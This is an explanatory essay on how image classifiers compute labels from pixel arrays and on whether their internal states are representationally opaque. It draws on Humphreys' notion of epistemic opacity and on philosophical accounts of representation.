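# Representational opacity of image classifiers and the kinds of opacity in machine learning models

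## What does an image classifier take in, and what does it compute?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned from labelled examples rather than written by a programmer. Classifiers flag defects on production lines and grade medical scans, and similar networks process the pictures that users give to chatbots. Describing what happens between the image and the label is harder than measuring how often the label is right. Philosophers use the term representational opacity for cases where people cannot say what a model's internal representations stand for. Whether the term fits image classifiers depends on what their internal states are and whether those states stand for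 anything.

### From a photograph to a pixel array

A camera's sensor measures the light falling on each point of a grid, and software stores the measurements, commonly as whole numbers from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). A black-and-white picture needs one number per point, or pixel, and a colour picture needs three, for red, green and blue. This grid of numbers, called the pixel array, is all that a classifier receives. For this reason, Rheinwerk Computing's *How Machines Interpret Visual Data Using Neural Networks* calls it somewhat misleading to say that a computer "looks at" an image.

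The array is usually much smaller than the photograph. Most networks take images of a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software first crops or shrinks the photograph and rescales the numbers to a convenient range. A colour image of that size consists of 150,528 numbers. A twelve-megapixel photograph shrunk to that size has fewer than one pixel for every two hundred in the original. The array has no separate entry for the photograph's depicted content. If the photograph shows a dog on grass, no number is labelled as part of the dog.

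### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, adds up the products together with one further constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice of function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The unit then computes

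a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

and the result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. The first layer works on the pixel array, the next layer works on the first layer's activations, and so on up to a last layer that produces one score for each label. The fixed function matters more than its simplicity suggests, because without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Where an activation, or a pattern of activations over many units, rises and falls with some property of the input, that property is a feature that the network tracks. People may or may not have a word for it.

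The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A standard training set is ImageNet, which in the version that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, used holds 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. The training program runs an image through the network and compares the output with the label that people gave the image. It then computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual loss for classifiers is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. Calculus supplies, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little, and the program moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

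w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Repeated over many batches of images, this procedure is gradient descent. Weinman, in *Readings*, for a university course in computer vision, sums it up as "iteratively taking small steps toward improvement".

Engineers choose a classifier's architecture, meaning the order of the operations and the number and size of the layers, and training sets the values of the weights (*Image Classification with CNNs*, notes on a 2025 Stanford lecture). No one specifies which features the network should track to arrive at a label. In an ordinary classifier, the weights stay fixed after training, so the finished program always computes the same mathematical function from pixel arrays to scores.

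### Three designs

The oldest design is the fully connected network. The pixel array is read row by row into one long list, and every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every number in the list. With 150,528 inputs, a first layer of a thousand units needs about 150 million weights. Vertically adjacent pixels end up hundreds of places apart in the list, and nothing in the design marks them as neighbours. The *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way before training would give similar results.

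Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested how well fully connected networks classify images after large-scale training. Their networks reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, but 58% on ImageNet with corrected labels. The best network of Dosovitskiy and colleagues had scored 90.72% on the same ImageNet test three years earlier. Bachmann and colleagues also reported that earlier image results for fully connected networks were hard to find, since theorists study these networks far more than practitioners use them.

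A convolutional network starts from the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The program lays the filter over one corner of the array, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a bias, and writes down the result. It then slides the filter along by a pixel and repeats the sum, until it has covered the whole array. The results form a new grid, a map of where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. (Mathematicians would call the operation cross-correlation, so "convolutional" is, Dive into Deep Learning admits, a misnomer.)

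A filter uses the same weights at every position, so a 3 by 3 filter over three colours needs only 27 weights and a bias, and a layer of 64 such filters needs 1,792 parameters (weights and biases together). The ReLU follows the filters, and a pooling step follows some layers. Pooling may keep only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the height and width of the maps. Filters in the next layer work on the maps that the earlier filters produced, so activations in deeper layers depend on wider regions of the image. After two 3 by 3 layers in a row, each activation depends on 5 by 5 pixels. A fully connected layer at the end turns the last maps into scores. Stanford's computer vision course runs a small example in the web browser, with 17 layers and 7,000 parameters, that sorts CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes. Training finds the filters in a convolutional network, whereas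 engineers used to design collections of filters by hand, according to the lecture notes in MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024).

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced, borrows its architecture from language models. It treats an image as a sequence of patches in the way that a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. The computation runs as follows for a 224 by 224 image and patches of 16 by 16 pixels:

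1. The program cuts the array into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all, and writes each patch out as a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3).
2. A trained matrix converts each list into a vector of fixed length, and the program puts one extra trained vector, the class token, at the head of the sequence.
3. To each of the 197 vectors the program adds a position embedding, a trained vector that belongs to that place in the sequence. Without it, the rest of the network would have no information about where a patch came from.
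4. In each layer, self-attention mixes the vectors. Trained matrices derive a query, a key and a value from every vector. The match between one vector's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value flows in, so the proportions of the mixture differ from image to image. A small fully connected network then processes each vector separately.
5. After the last layer, the program takes the final state of the class token and computes the class scores from it.

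The smallest network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 such layers and 86 million parameters, and the largest has 32 layers and 632 million. Very little in the design is specific to images. Convolution builds the two-dimensional neighbourhood into every layer, whereas a vision transformer's position embeddings start with no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn spatial relations during training. It therefore needs more data. When trained on ImageNet alone, without strong safeguards against overfitting, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on sets of 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or outperformed them.

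### Which designs are in use in 2026

Convolutional networks were the default from about 2012 to 2020. The large general-purpose networks that other developers download and adapt are now mostly vision transformers. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), for example, compares its own design with five widely used ones, all of them vision transformers. Convolutional networks remain common in more specialised work. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) calls them a strong and widely adopted baseline in a field where the task is often to locate small defects precisely. *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026) compares six widely used networks for grading diabetic eye disease, four of them convolutional and two of them transformers. There are also hybrids of the two types, and attention-free designs built from fully connected layers, which work on patches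 rather than on one long list of pixels.

Most multimodal language models, which take pictures along with text, contain a vision encoder, which is an image network without the final scoring layer. Its output vectors pass through a small connecting network into the language model, which processes them alongside the vectors for words. These encoders are closely related to classifiers, but many learn from pairs of images and captions instead of a fixed list of labels. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 70 encoder configurations in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Most were vision transformers, and only one entry is named after a convolutional design.

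Some developers leave out the encoder. The input is still a pixel array cut into patches, but the patches go into the language model after a single conversion step. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained models with and without an encoder side by side. The models without one needed more computation to reach the same loss on multimodal material at every scale tested, but the gap narrowed as the scale grew. Extrapolating from these smaller runs, they predict that the gap will close at around 10²² arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of their estimate for a recent flagship model, and considerably later for captioning and for reading text in images.

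### An edge filter worked through

For example, consider a 3 by 3 patch of a black-and-white image, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A filter can subtract the patch's left column from its right column.

| Row | Patch | Filter weights | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.7 |
| Bottom | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.7 |

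The products add up to 2.2. Adding the bias of −0.5 gives 1.7, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive, so the activation is 1.7. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel, the total is −0.5, and the activation is 0. The mirror image of the original patch gives a total of −2.7, so its activation is also 0. A positive activation thus indicates that the image gets brighter from left to right at this spot.

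Suppose the network has only three labels, and its final scores are 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and −1 for "bus". The standard way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which add up to about 10.48. The probabilities are therefore roughly 0.705 for "dog", 0.259 for "cat" and 0.035 for "bus", and the program prints "dog".

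If the image came from the training set with the label "dog", the loss is −ln 0.705, or about 0.35. With the label "cat", it would be 1.35. The rate of change of this loss with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1, which is −0.295 when the label is "dog". If the network were so shallow that the edge activation of 1.7 fed directly into the score for "dog", the rate of change for the connecting weight would be −0.295 × 1.7, or about −0.50. With a step size of 0.01, the weight would go up by 0.005. Training consists of an enormous number of such updates.

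### Arithmetic that recognises dogs

The edge filter and other small filters are easy to describe in words. For example, the MIT notes apply the weights −1, 1, −1 to a row of pixels that reads 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The sum is positive only at the 1 that stands alone, so the filter detects isolated bright pixels. Even for small filters, these descriptions leave something out, since many different patches would give the edge filter's activation of 1.7, including a sharp edge that covers two rows and fades in the third. A few layers further on, a unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units, perhaps hundreds of them, and the resulting sum need not match any property that people have a name for.

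Stanford's course tells its students that by the end they "will know exactly what all these numbers mean", referring to the numbers that describe the architecture, such as the 17 layers and the 3 by 3 filters. Students can understand those numbers without knowing what the 7,000 trained parameters or the activations they produce mean, even though anyone with the file can inspect every one of them.

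Engineers nevertheless speak as if the intermediate numbers had a meaning. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call the final state of the class token the "image representation". In *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, Goldenfein (2019) describes computer vision generally as turning measurements into "representations", which he puts in quotation marks, and then into classifications. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a representation. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes a functional conception of representation from a relational one and finds disagreement over the details of each.

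A good classifier labels most photographs of dogs correctly, and people describe this as recognising dogs. Each step of the computation is a multiplication, an addition or a comparison, and "dog" is only a name that people attached to one of the outputs. Someone who can read every weight, and could in principle recompute every activation by hand, often cannot say what a given number in the middle of the calculation represents, or whether it represents anything.

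## What is representational opacity?

The vocabulary for this situation comes from Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia. He wrote mainly about computer simulation, which uses a program to work out what a scientific model predicts when no one can solve its equations on paper. According to Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, Humphreys saw about thirty years ago that the debates over Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a result from many random trials, might also bear on neural networks. A network can be an inscrutable table of numbers and still help people gain knowledge. Humphreys' general term for this inscrutability was epistemic opacity, and representational opacity is a later, narrower term.

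### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, spoke simply of processes that are "epistemically opaque". According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a computation can be opaque because it runs too fast for people to follow in detail or because no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* (2022) quotes the book's definition of the opposite condition, transparency: a process is transparent to people who can break it into steps that are methodologically acceptable both individually and together.

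Four years later, Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, split the notion into a weaker and a stronger one. (The article appeared in print in 2009, and most writers cite it by that year.) A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if it has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element. If E is the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) is what X knows at t, the weaker condition is

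E ⊄ K(X, t),

and the stronger condition is that this holds for every state of knowledge that X's nature permits.

Opacity in this sense is a property of processes. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, points out that an algorithm or equation is therefore not opaque in itself, although a process that uses it may be. For a classifier, the process might be a single run from pixel array to label or the whole of training, and a person could know a lot about one and little about the other.

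Opacity is also relative to an agent and a time. An engineer may understand a program that her manager does not, and she may not have understood it herself a year ago. The agent need not be human. Greif notes that Humphreys allowed for computer-based science that artificial systems can follow but people cannot.

The "epistemically relevant elements" are the least settled part of the definition. Humphreys says only that which elements count as relevant depends on the kind of process. His example is a mathematical proof in which one reader treats a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to state. He also recalls an old question about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it before they can know that its display is accurate. Greif adds that people have different interests in the same model, and that often no common standard exists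 for what they need to know about it.

A single layer of a classifier shows how easily a process becomes essentially opaque. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a convolutional layer with 64 filters, each 3 by 3 over three colours, performs about 87 million multiplications (50,176 positions × 27 weights × 64 filters). Someone who did one multiplication per second without stopping would need two years and nine months for that layer alone. Humphreys described this sort of obstacle when he wrote that most simulations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen gives the same reason for calling many AI applications in science essentially opaque, and she counts image classifiers among these applications.

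However, none of the layer's 87 million multiplications is secret, and a person can check any one of them in a second. Essential opacity concerns the whole set of relevant elements, so a process can be essentially opaque to a person even if they could come to know any given element.

### "Given the nature of X"

The word "impossible" in the stronger definition can be read more or less strictly. Greif takes Humphreys to mean that a process is essentially opaque to people to the extent that they have no realistic means of overcoming their limited memory, speed and time. On this reading, Humphreys did not mean that the process has some hidden core, or that no one in any conceivable world could understand it. San Pedro interprets the definition in terms of the person's intrinsic capacities, which he assumes stay fixed while the person's knowledge grows.

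The two readings can lead to different conclusions when people use tools. A computer can print any activation, and software can search millions of them for a pattern. If "realistic means" include such software, people may be able to learn things about a network that they would never learn unaided. Humphreys' phrase "in practice" fits Greif's reading better. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to the emphasis on the person altogether, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved.

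Philosophers also disagree over whether opacity comes in degrees. Taken literally, the definitions make a process either opaque or not, since a single unknown element is enough to make it opaque. San Pedro complains that philosophers mostly discuss opacity this way, and he argues for degrees by comparing cases. One person can know more about a process on Friday than on Monday, two people can know different amounts about it at the same time, and one person can find two processes opaque to different degrees. San Pedro adds that learning reduces essential opacity, but only down to a level set by the person's nature.

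This seems right, and it is compatible with the definitions. Humphreys remarked that readers could construct definitions of "partially" and "fully" opaque. Measuring degrees of opacity is harder, and San Pedro leaves open whether anyone can do it objectively. Counting known elements would not work well, because someone who has checked a million multiplications in a classifier may understand its behaviour less well than someone who knows only that every dog in the training photographs stood on grass.

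San Pedro also asks whether people can make an opaque process less opaque. Humphreys says that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a computer, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. By his own definition, though, the old computation would be as opaque as before, and scientists would no longer rely on it. Similarly, explaining a large network by building a smaller, simpler one that gives similar answers may leave the large network as opaque as before.

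### From the calculation to what it stands for

Humphreys's 2008 article already contains a case in which knowing every step would not be enough. It quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking each molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already have these concepts from other theories. But in some agent-based simulations, where many simple simulated individuals interact, a new large-scale pattern appears, and scientists have to introduce a new description for it. People studying a trained classifier are in a comparable position, because they can print out every activation but often have no vocabulary for what the printout contains.

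The term for this difficulty appears in the title of Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, an essay in *New Literary History* about big data as a form of commerce and a form of knowledge. The co-author is Rafael Alvarado, according to The Living Library's notice of the essay, not the Ramón Alvarado who wrote on the sources of opacity in 2021. Humphreys lectured on "Big Data and Representational Opaqueness" the same year as the essay, according to his University of Virginia curriculum vitae.

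In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) reconstructs how the idea developed from there, although he thinks Humphreys drew too gloomy a conclusion from it about the place of people in science. Ratti quotes a passage from the 2017 essay in which Alvarado and Humphreys describe representations with features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts". They ask whether some of these are "permanently unknowable", but do not answer the question in the quoted passage.

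In a 2020 chapter, *Why automated science should be cautiously welcome*, Humphreys asked whether automated science has its own styles of representation. According to Ratti, he answered yes, above all for deep neural networks, which have many layers. People build the hardware, software and architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the internal representations, which may concern aspects of reality that people are "perhaps not even able to interpret". This goes beyond his 2008 position, which described a "hybrid scenario" where people and machines share the scientific work and the representations balance the needs of both. Ordinary training only lowers the loss, so it does nothing to balance those needs in a network's internal states.

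Another chapter, *Epistemic opacity and epistemic inaccessibility* (2021), applied the term "representational opacity" to deep networks. Ratti finds that the term covers two things there: how a network arrives at its model, and what the resulting representations stand for. On the first, Humphreys mentions, for instance, that people do not know the relevant details of the algorithm that updates the network during training. This is puzzling as a claim about gradient descent, because engineers choose the update rule and it fits on one line. Perhaps he meant that no one can say why a long series of updates ended in these particular weights. The second, narrower sense is the important one for image classifiers.

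As Ratti presents it, Humphreys' argument is about deep networks in general. Ratti does not say whether Humphreys thinks an image classifier works on images or on pixel values. The chapter's remarks about pixels are Ratti's own.

### The argument step by step

Put together from the texts of 2017, 2020 and 2021, the argument runs as follows:

1. The machine builds its own representations.
2. These representations are implicit. To find out what one of them refers to, a person has to draw inferences from it or transform it into something else.
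3. They are also distributed. Many units share in representing one feature, and each unit takes part in representing many features.
4. For deep networks, people often do not know the methods that would make the required inferences.
5. People therefore often cannot say what the representations stand for.
6. Some representations may concern aspects of the world for which people have no concepts, and people may never be able to say what these stand for.

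Ratti illustrates the first step with brain scans. A psychiatrist helping to design a program by hand might choose to measure cortical thickness, and colleagues can ask why. When a convolutional network derives its own quantities from the same scans, they may have no clear meaning in psychiatry, and there is no designer to ask about them. But machine-built representations can also be easy to interpret, since training can produce simple edge filters.

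An implicit representation is not necessarily opaque either. A photograph of a dog in a compressed file is implicit in Humphreys' sense, since no one can tell from the stored bytes that they encode a dog. But the method for decompressing them is public, and any phone can apply it. So the second step produces opacity only in combination with the fourth.

The third step needs an example. Most scientific models are local, in that their elements stand for separate elements of the thing modelled. In the formula for the swing of a pendulum, one letter stands for the length of the string and another for the strength of gravity. Suppose instead that a network has three units which between them track two features of an image, the strength of a furry texture, f, and the strength of a round outline, r. Training has produced these activations:

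unit 1 = 2f + r, unit 2 = f + 2r, unit 3 = f + r.

| Image | f | r | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry, not round | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Round, not furry | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Slightly furry, fairly round | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 has the same activation for the first three images, so its value is not enough to tell which feature is present. Neither unit 1 nor unit 2 is enough on its own either, since an activation of 3 in unit 1 could come from a strongly round outline or from a weaker furry texture with no roundness. Together, though, the three units determine both features, because subtracting unit 3 from unit 1 gives f and subtracting it from unit 2 gives r.

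Those subtractions are the inference that an implicit representation requires, and they are easy only for someone who has the three equations. A researcher who starts from a trained network has the activations but no list of features. She could also use unit 3 alone to get the sum of the two features, and subtract unit 2 from unit 1 to get their difference. The sum and difference describe each image as fully as f and r do, so arithmetic alone does not determine which pair the network represents, if it represents either. In a real classifier, the mixture may involve hundreds of units, and the ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so simple subtraction may not recover any features.

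The fourth step is a claim about what people knew when Humphreys wrote, so it can go out of date. If researchers find a reliable method for some internal states, the fifth step fails for those states, even though they still came from training and remain distributed. So representational opacity, like epistemic opacity, has a weak form that is relative to a time.

The sixth step would give representational opacity a strong form, which demands more than essential epistemic opacity does. The convolutional layer met the standard for essential epistemic opacity because no one could get through all 87 million multiplications. A permanently unknowable representation would be a single item that people could never understand, however long they studied it. Steps 1 to 5 do not establish that any exist. People can learn to recognise and name many things they have no word for, as scientists do with the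 new patterns in agent-based simulations. Humphreys is suitably cautious in writing "perhaps", and the sixth step is best read as a possibility that the earlier steps leave open.

### Unreadable representations and absent ones

All six steps assume that the network has representations. A classifier's internal states may stand for something that people cannot identify, or they may stand for nothing and only be intermediate results in computing a label. These two claims are easy to confuse, and either would explain why an engineer cannot say what an activation of 1.7 deep in a network means.

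Undeciphered texts present a similar choice. Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, is writing that no one today can read. The Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in unknown characters, has also never been deciphered, but scholars disagree about whether its text means anything, and the failure to read it is consistent with both views. Similarly, the failure to interpret a network's activations is not evidence that they have hidden content, nor is it good evidence that they have none. The three-unit example can't settle the question, because its units track fur and roundness by stipulation.

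The answer may also depend on what "representation" means. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* discusses patterns of activation, in networks and in human brains, as representations in the functional rather than the relational sense. Such a pattern might count as a representation because of its role inside the network, but this leaves open whether it stands for anything outside the network.

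Greif's account suggests that asking what a single activation stands for may be asking at the wrong level. A single brushstroke in a picture can depict something, but he compares the computational elements of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing individually and contribute to meaning only as parts of words and sentences. If this is true of classifiers, being unable to say what one activation stands for tells us little about the network as a whole. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes a recent debate among philosophers of science about whether deep networks, taken as a whole, represent the phenomena that scientists use them to study. The debate matters to them because, on the dominant view, people can learn about a phenomenon from a model only if the model represents it.

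A classifier without representations cannot be representationally opaque, because it has no content for people to fail to understand. It would still be epistemically opaque, because people could not follow its 87 million multiplications whether or not they represent anything. Better interpretation methods may eventually make a classifier's representations readable, if it has any. If it has none, the same methods might still produce neat descriptions of the activations, but researchers would be supplying the meaning.

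## What would it take for a classifier to represent an image?

The claim that a classifier represents an image can mean at least three things. Given a snapshot of a beagle on a lawn, the classifier might represent the arrangement of light and colour, a brown and white patch surrounded by green. It might represent the depicted content, a beagle on grass. Or it might represent the snapshot as a picture, that is, as a flat object that depicts a beagle.

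None of these guarantees the others. A photocopier reproduces an arrangement of light and dark, but nothing in it responds specifically to beagles. Someone who hears about the snapshot over the telephone can think of the beagle without knowing where it stands in the frame. A pet that barks at a dog on television apparently recognises a dog without recognising that it is seeing a picture.

The relevant evidence depends on what the classifier is thought to represent. If it represents light and colour, some of its internal states should change when the brown patch in a photo of a beagle moves or turns grey, even though the animal is still a beagle. If it represents depicted content, some states should stay much the same for beagles in sun and in shade, but change when a brown and white cushion replaces the beagle. To represent pictures as pictures, it would need states that distinguish a beagle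 from a poster of one and also track what the two have in common.

### Vehicle and content

According to *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025), cognitive scientists often posit representations to explain how a person, an animal or a machine manages a task. A representation in this sense is something inside the system that stands for something else, often outside it. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it stands for the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the roads are the content.

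*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, applies the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content to image classifiers. The vehicle might be the activation of one unit, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed mixture of many units' activations. The content might be a dog's head, a curve or fur. The post shows that well-known papers on the inner workings of networks use "feature" both for a detector inside the network and for the property it detects. This blurs the question of content (whether a network represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things) with the question of vehicle (which layer or units do the representing).

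A vehicle need not resemble its content. The printed word "red" can be black, and an activation of 1.7 has no fur.

### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that people in machine learning often use "representation" to mean any intermediate activation. Every classifier has representations in that sense. She takes a more demanding notion from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation can misrepresent the property. Harding writes about language models but intends her arguments to apply to many kinds of neural network. She regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

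The information that an activation h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone reads the activation, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits. Carrying information is easy. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, without any cognitive system being there to use it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a rock with a thermometer. Both convey information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it. On the paper's terminology, information is always true, while a representation may be false.

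The other two conditions depend on what the system is supposed to do. Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* gives an influential account of this. As Harding summarises it, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about the property and this information helps explain how the system performs a "task function". A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. For a classifier, the obvious candidate is labelling photographs correctly, since training stabilises that behaviour.

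### A unit that responds to dog ears

Suppose that a unit in a late layer of a classifier tends to have a high activation for photographs of floppy dog ears. A researcher tests it on 500 photographs that show such ears and 500 that don't. The activation is high for 450 of the photographs with floppy ears and 50 of those without. Before she reads the activation, her uncertainty about whether a photograph shows floppy ears is 1 bit. Once she knows whether the activation is high, she can guess correctly nine times out of ten, and her remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The unit therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether a photograph shows floppy ears.

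The activation could carry those 0.53 bits even if all its outgoing weights were zero and nothing later in the network depended on it. To test for use, the researcher removes only that information, for instance by fixing the activation at its average. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse, and Harding adds that it should get worse in an expected way. For example, a beagle in a photograph might differ from a prick-eared breed mainly in its ears. If the intervention changes the probabilities for the two breeds from 90% and 10% to roughly 50% each, the network was using the information about ears. If it makes "school bus" more probable than "beagle" instead, it has probably disturbed something else.

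Now suppose the activation is also high for a folded leather glove, and the classifier returns "beagle". In Harding's test for error, the researcher corrects the state by lowering the activation to a value typical of photographs without ears. If the output changes to "glove", she has evidence that the unit misrepresented the glove as an ear.

Perhaps the unit instead represents floppy brown flaps, in which case its response to the glove was correct, since the glove is one. Philosophers have long argued over a similar problem about frogs, whose brains contain a state that triggers a snap of the tongue. The state might represent flies, frog food or small dark moving things, and in a normal pond the same objects are usually all three. Similarly, if every flap in the classifier's training photographs was an ear, "ear" and "flap" fit its training equally well.

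*Use and usability* (2026) describes two ways to allow for error. One is to assume that some things matter more to the system than others. If faces matter more to an animal than face-like objects do, a state that responds to both can misrepresent a face-like object as a face. The other is to count only information in a usable format, such as what a simple linear decoder can extract, and to treat the best decoder's mistakes as misrepresentations. Both require an assumption about the system's needs or abilities that does not follow from the correlations alone. For the ear unit, the labels give some reason to prefer "ear", since flaps helped to tell breeds apart only because they were ears. But someone who cares more about predicting the unit's response to gloves could reasonably prefer the other description.

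*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but argues that a test for representation can omit the error condition, because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. This may be right if the question is whether a state represents anything at all. The condition is harder to drop when asking what the state represents, because "ear" and "flap" differ in whether the glove counts as a mistake.

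The philosopher Frances Egan has a more general worry, which Shea takes up in a reply to his critics. She argues that, on his account, the contents of representations add nothing to the explanation. In any single run, the ear unit's activation, the weights and the arithmetic are enough to explain the label "beagle", without reference to ears. However, the arithmetic alone does not explain why the same weights give the right label for thousands of new photographs. Part of the explanation is that beagles have floppy ears.

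The error condition also complicates the claim that a classifier represents light and colour, which might seem the easiest things for it to represent. The edge filter that subtracts a patch's left column from its right column computes an exact function of nine numbers, so it can be wrong only about something other than those numbers. For example, if a faulty point on the camera's sensor produces a false edge, the filter's activation indicates a change in brightness that was not in the light. So even to represent light and colour, a classifier must represent something outside the pixel array.

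### "Only statistical patterns"

Some writers on computer vision and visual culture doubt that "seeing" or "representing" is the right word for what these systems do. Goldenfein writes that they "do not see – they measure". Many different scenes could produce the same measurements, so the system can only assign probabilities to states of the world. He discusses a study in which researchers used 1,856 identity photographs, about half of them of people with criminal convictions, to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The researchers reported that only high-dimensional statistics revealed the difference, and that looking at the faces or taking simple measurements of them did not. Others have strongly challenged the science behind such profiling, and the researchers' account does not show that people could not have seen a difference between the two sets of pictures. Goldenfein is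 interested in the kind of knowledge that such studies claim to produce, which comes from statistics rather than from looking.

Mackenzie and Munster (2019), in *Platform Seeing*, go further and argue that large collections of images now support a kind of perception they call "invisual", in which relations between images matter more than what any single image shows. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers fed it each board position as a 19 by 19 image and borrowed the architecture of image networks. Similar techniques are also used to analyse eye scans and to model energy use in data centres. Mackenzie and Munster consider it misleading to describe what such models contain as abstract representations of images.

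The strongest argument that a classifier learns only statistical patterns combines these points. A classifier receives numbers, and training favours any pattern in them that predicts the labels, whether or not it relates to what the picture shows. The same procedure works on arrays that are not pictures. A full account of how the network computes its output therefore need not mention dogs, which are involved only through the labels people supplied.

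A common reply is that the word "only" adds nothing here. The forum post *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* collects claims of this form, such as that a machine is not really multiplying matrices but just changing voltages, and that it is not really learning that dogs have fur but just predicting pixels. The post calls the voltage claim somewhat defensible and the rest indefensible, because anyone who accepts that voltages can amount to matrix multiplication has already accepted a higher-level description. It proposes that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is really doing. One task reduces to another if a machine that does the second can be used, with little extra work, to do the first.

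A simpler version of the reply distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the thing that represents, from its content, what it represents. A printed sentence is only ink on paper, but it can still be about dogs. Similarly, a statistical pattern in a network's activations could be a vehicle, and calling it statistical doesn't settle what it represents.

Both sides overstate their case. The argument from measurement would also rule out representation in people, because the human retina measures light too, and many different scenes could produce the same retinal image. Goldenfein himself describes computer vision as producing representations, and he mainly objects to the authority people give the results. The AlphaGo example shows that the architecture is not specific to pictures, but the trained weights are specific to their task. A network trained on Go positions would be useless for sorting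 dogs, so any content must come from training and use, not the architecture.

The forum post's criterion does not fit the post's own examples very well. With the right weights, someone can use a machine that multiplies matrices to label photographs of dogs, but they cannot use a machine that labels dogs to multiply arbitrary matrices, so the two tasks do not reduce to each other. A commenter on the post adds that exact mutual reduction is rare, and that where the fit is partial, the two descriptions lead to different predictions for unusual cases. Another commenter gives the example of a video-game engine, whose output looks much like that of a simulation of light in ordinary scenes. Because the engine takes shortcuts, someone who treated it as a true simulation would make bad predictions about strange reflective materials. A third commenter objects that people sometimes want to know about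 a machine's internals, not just its output. Representation is a case of this, since two networks could give the same labels and have quite different internal states.

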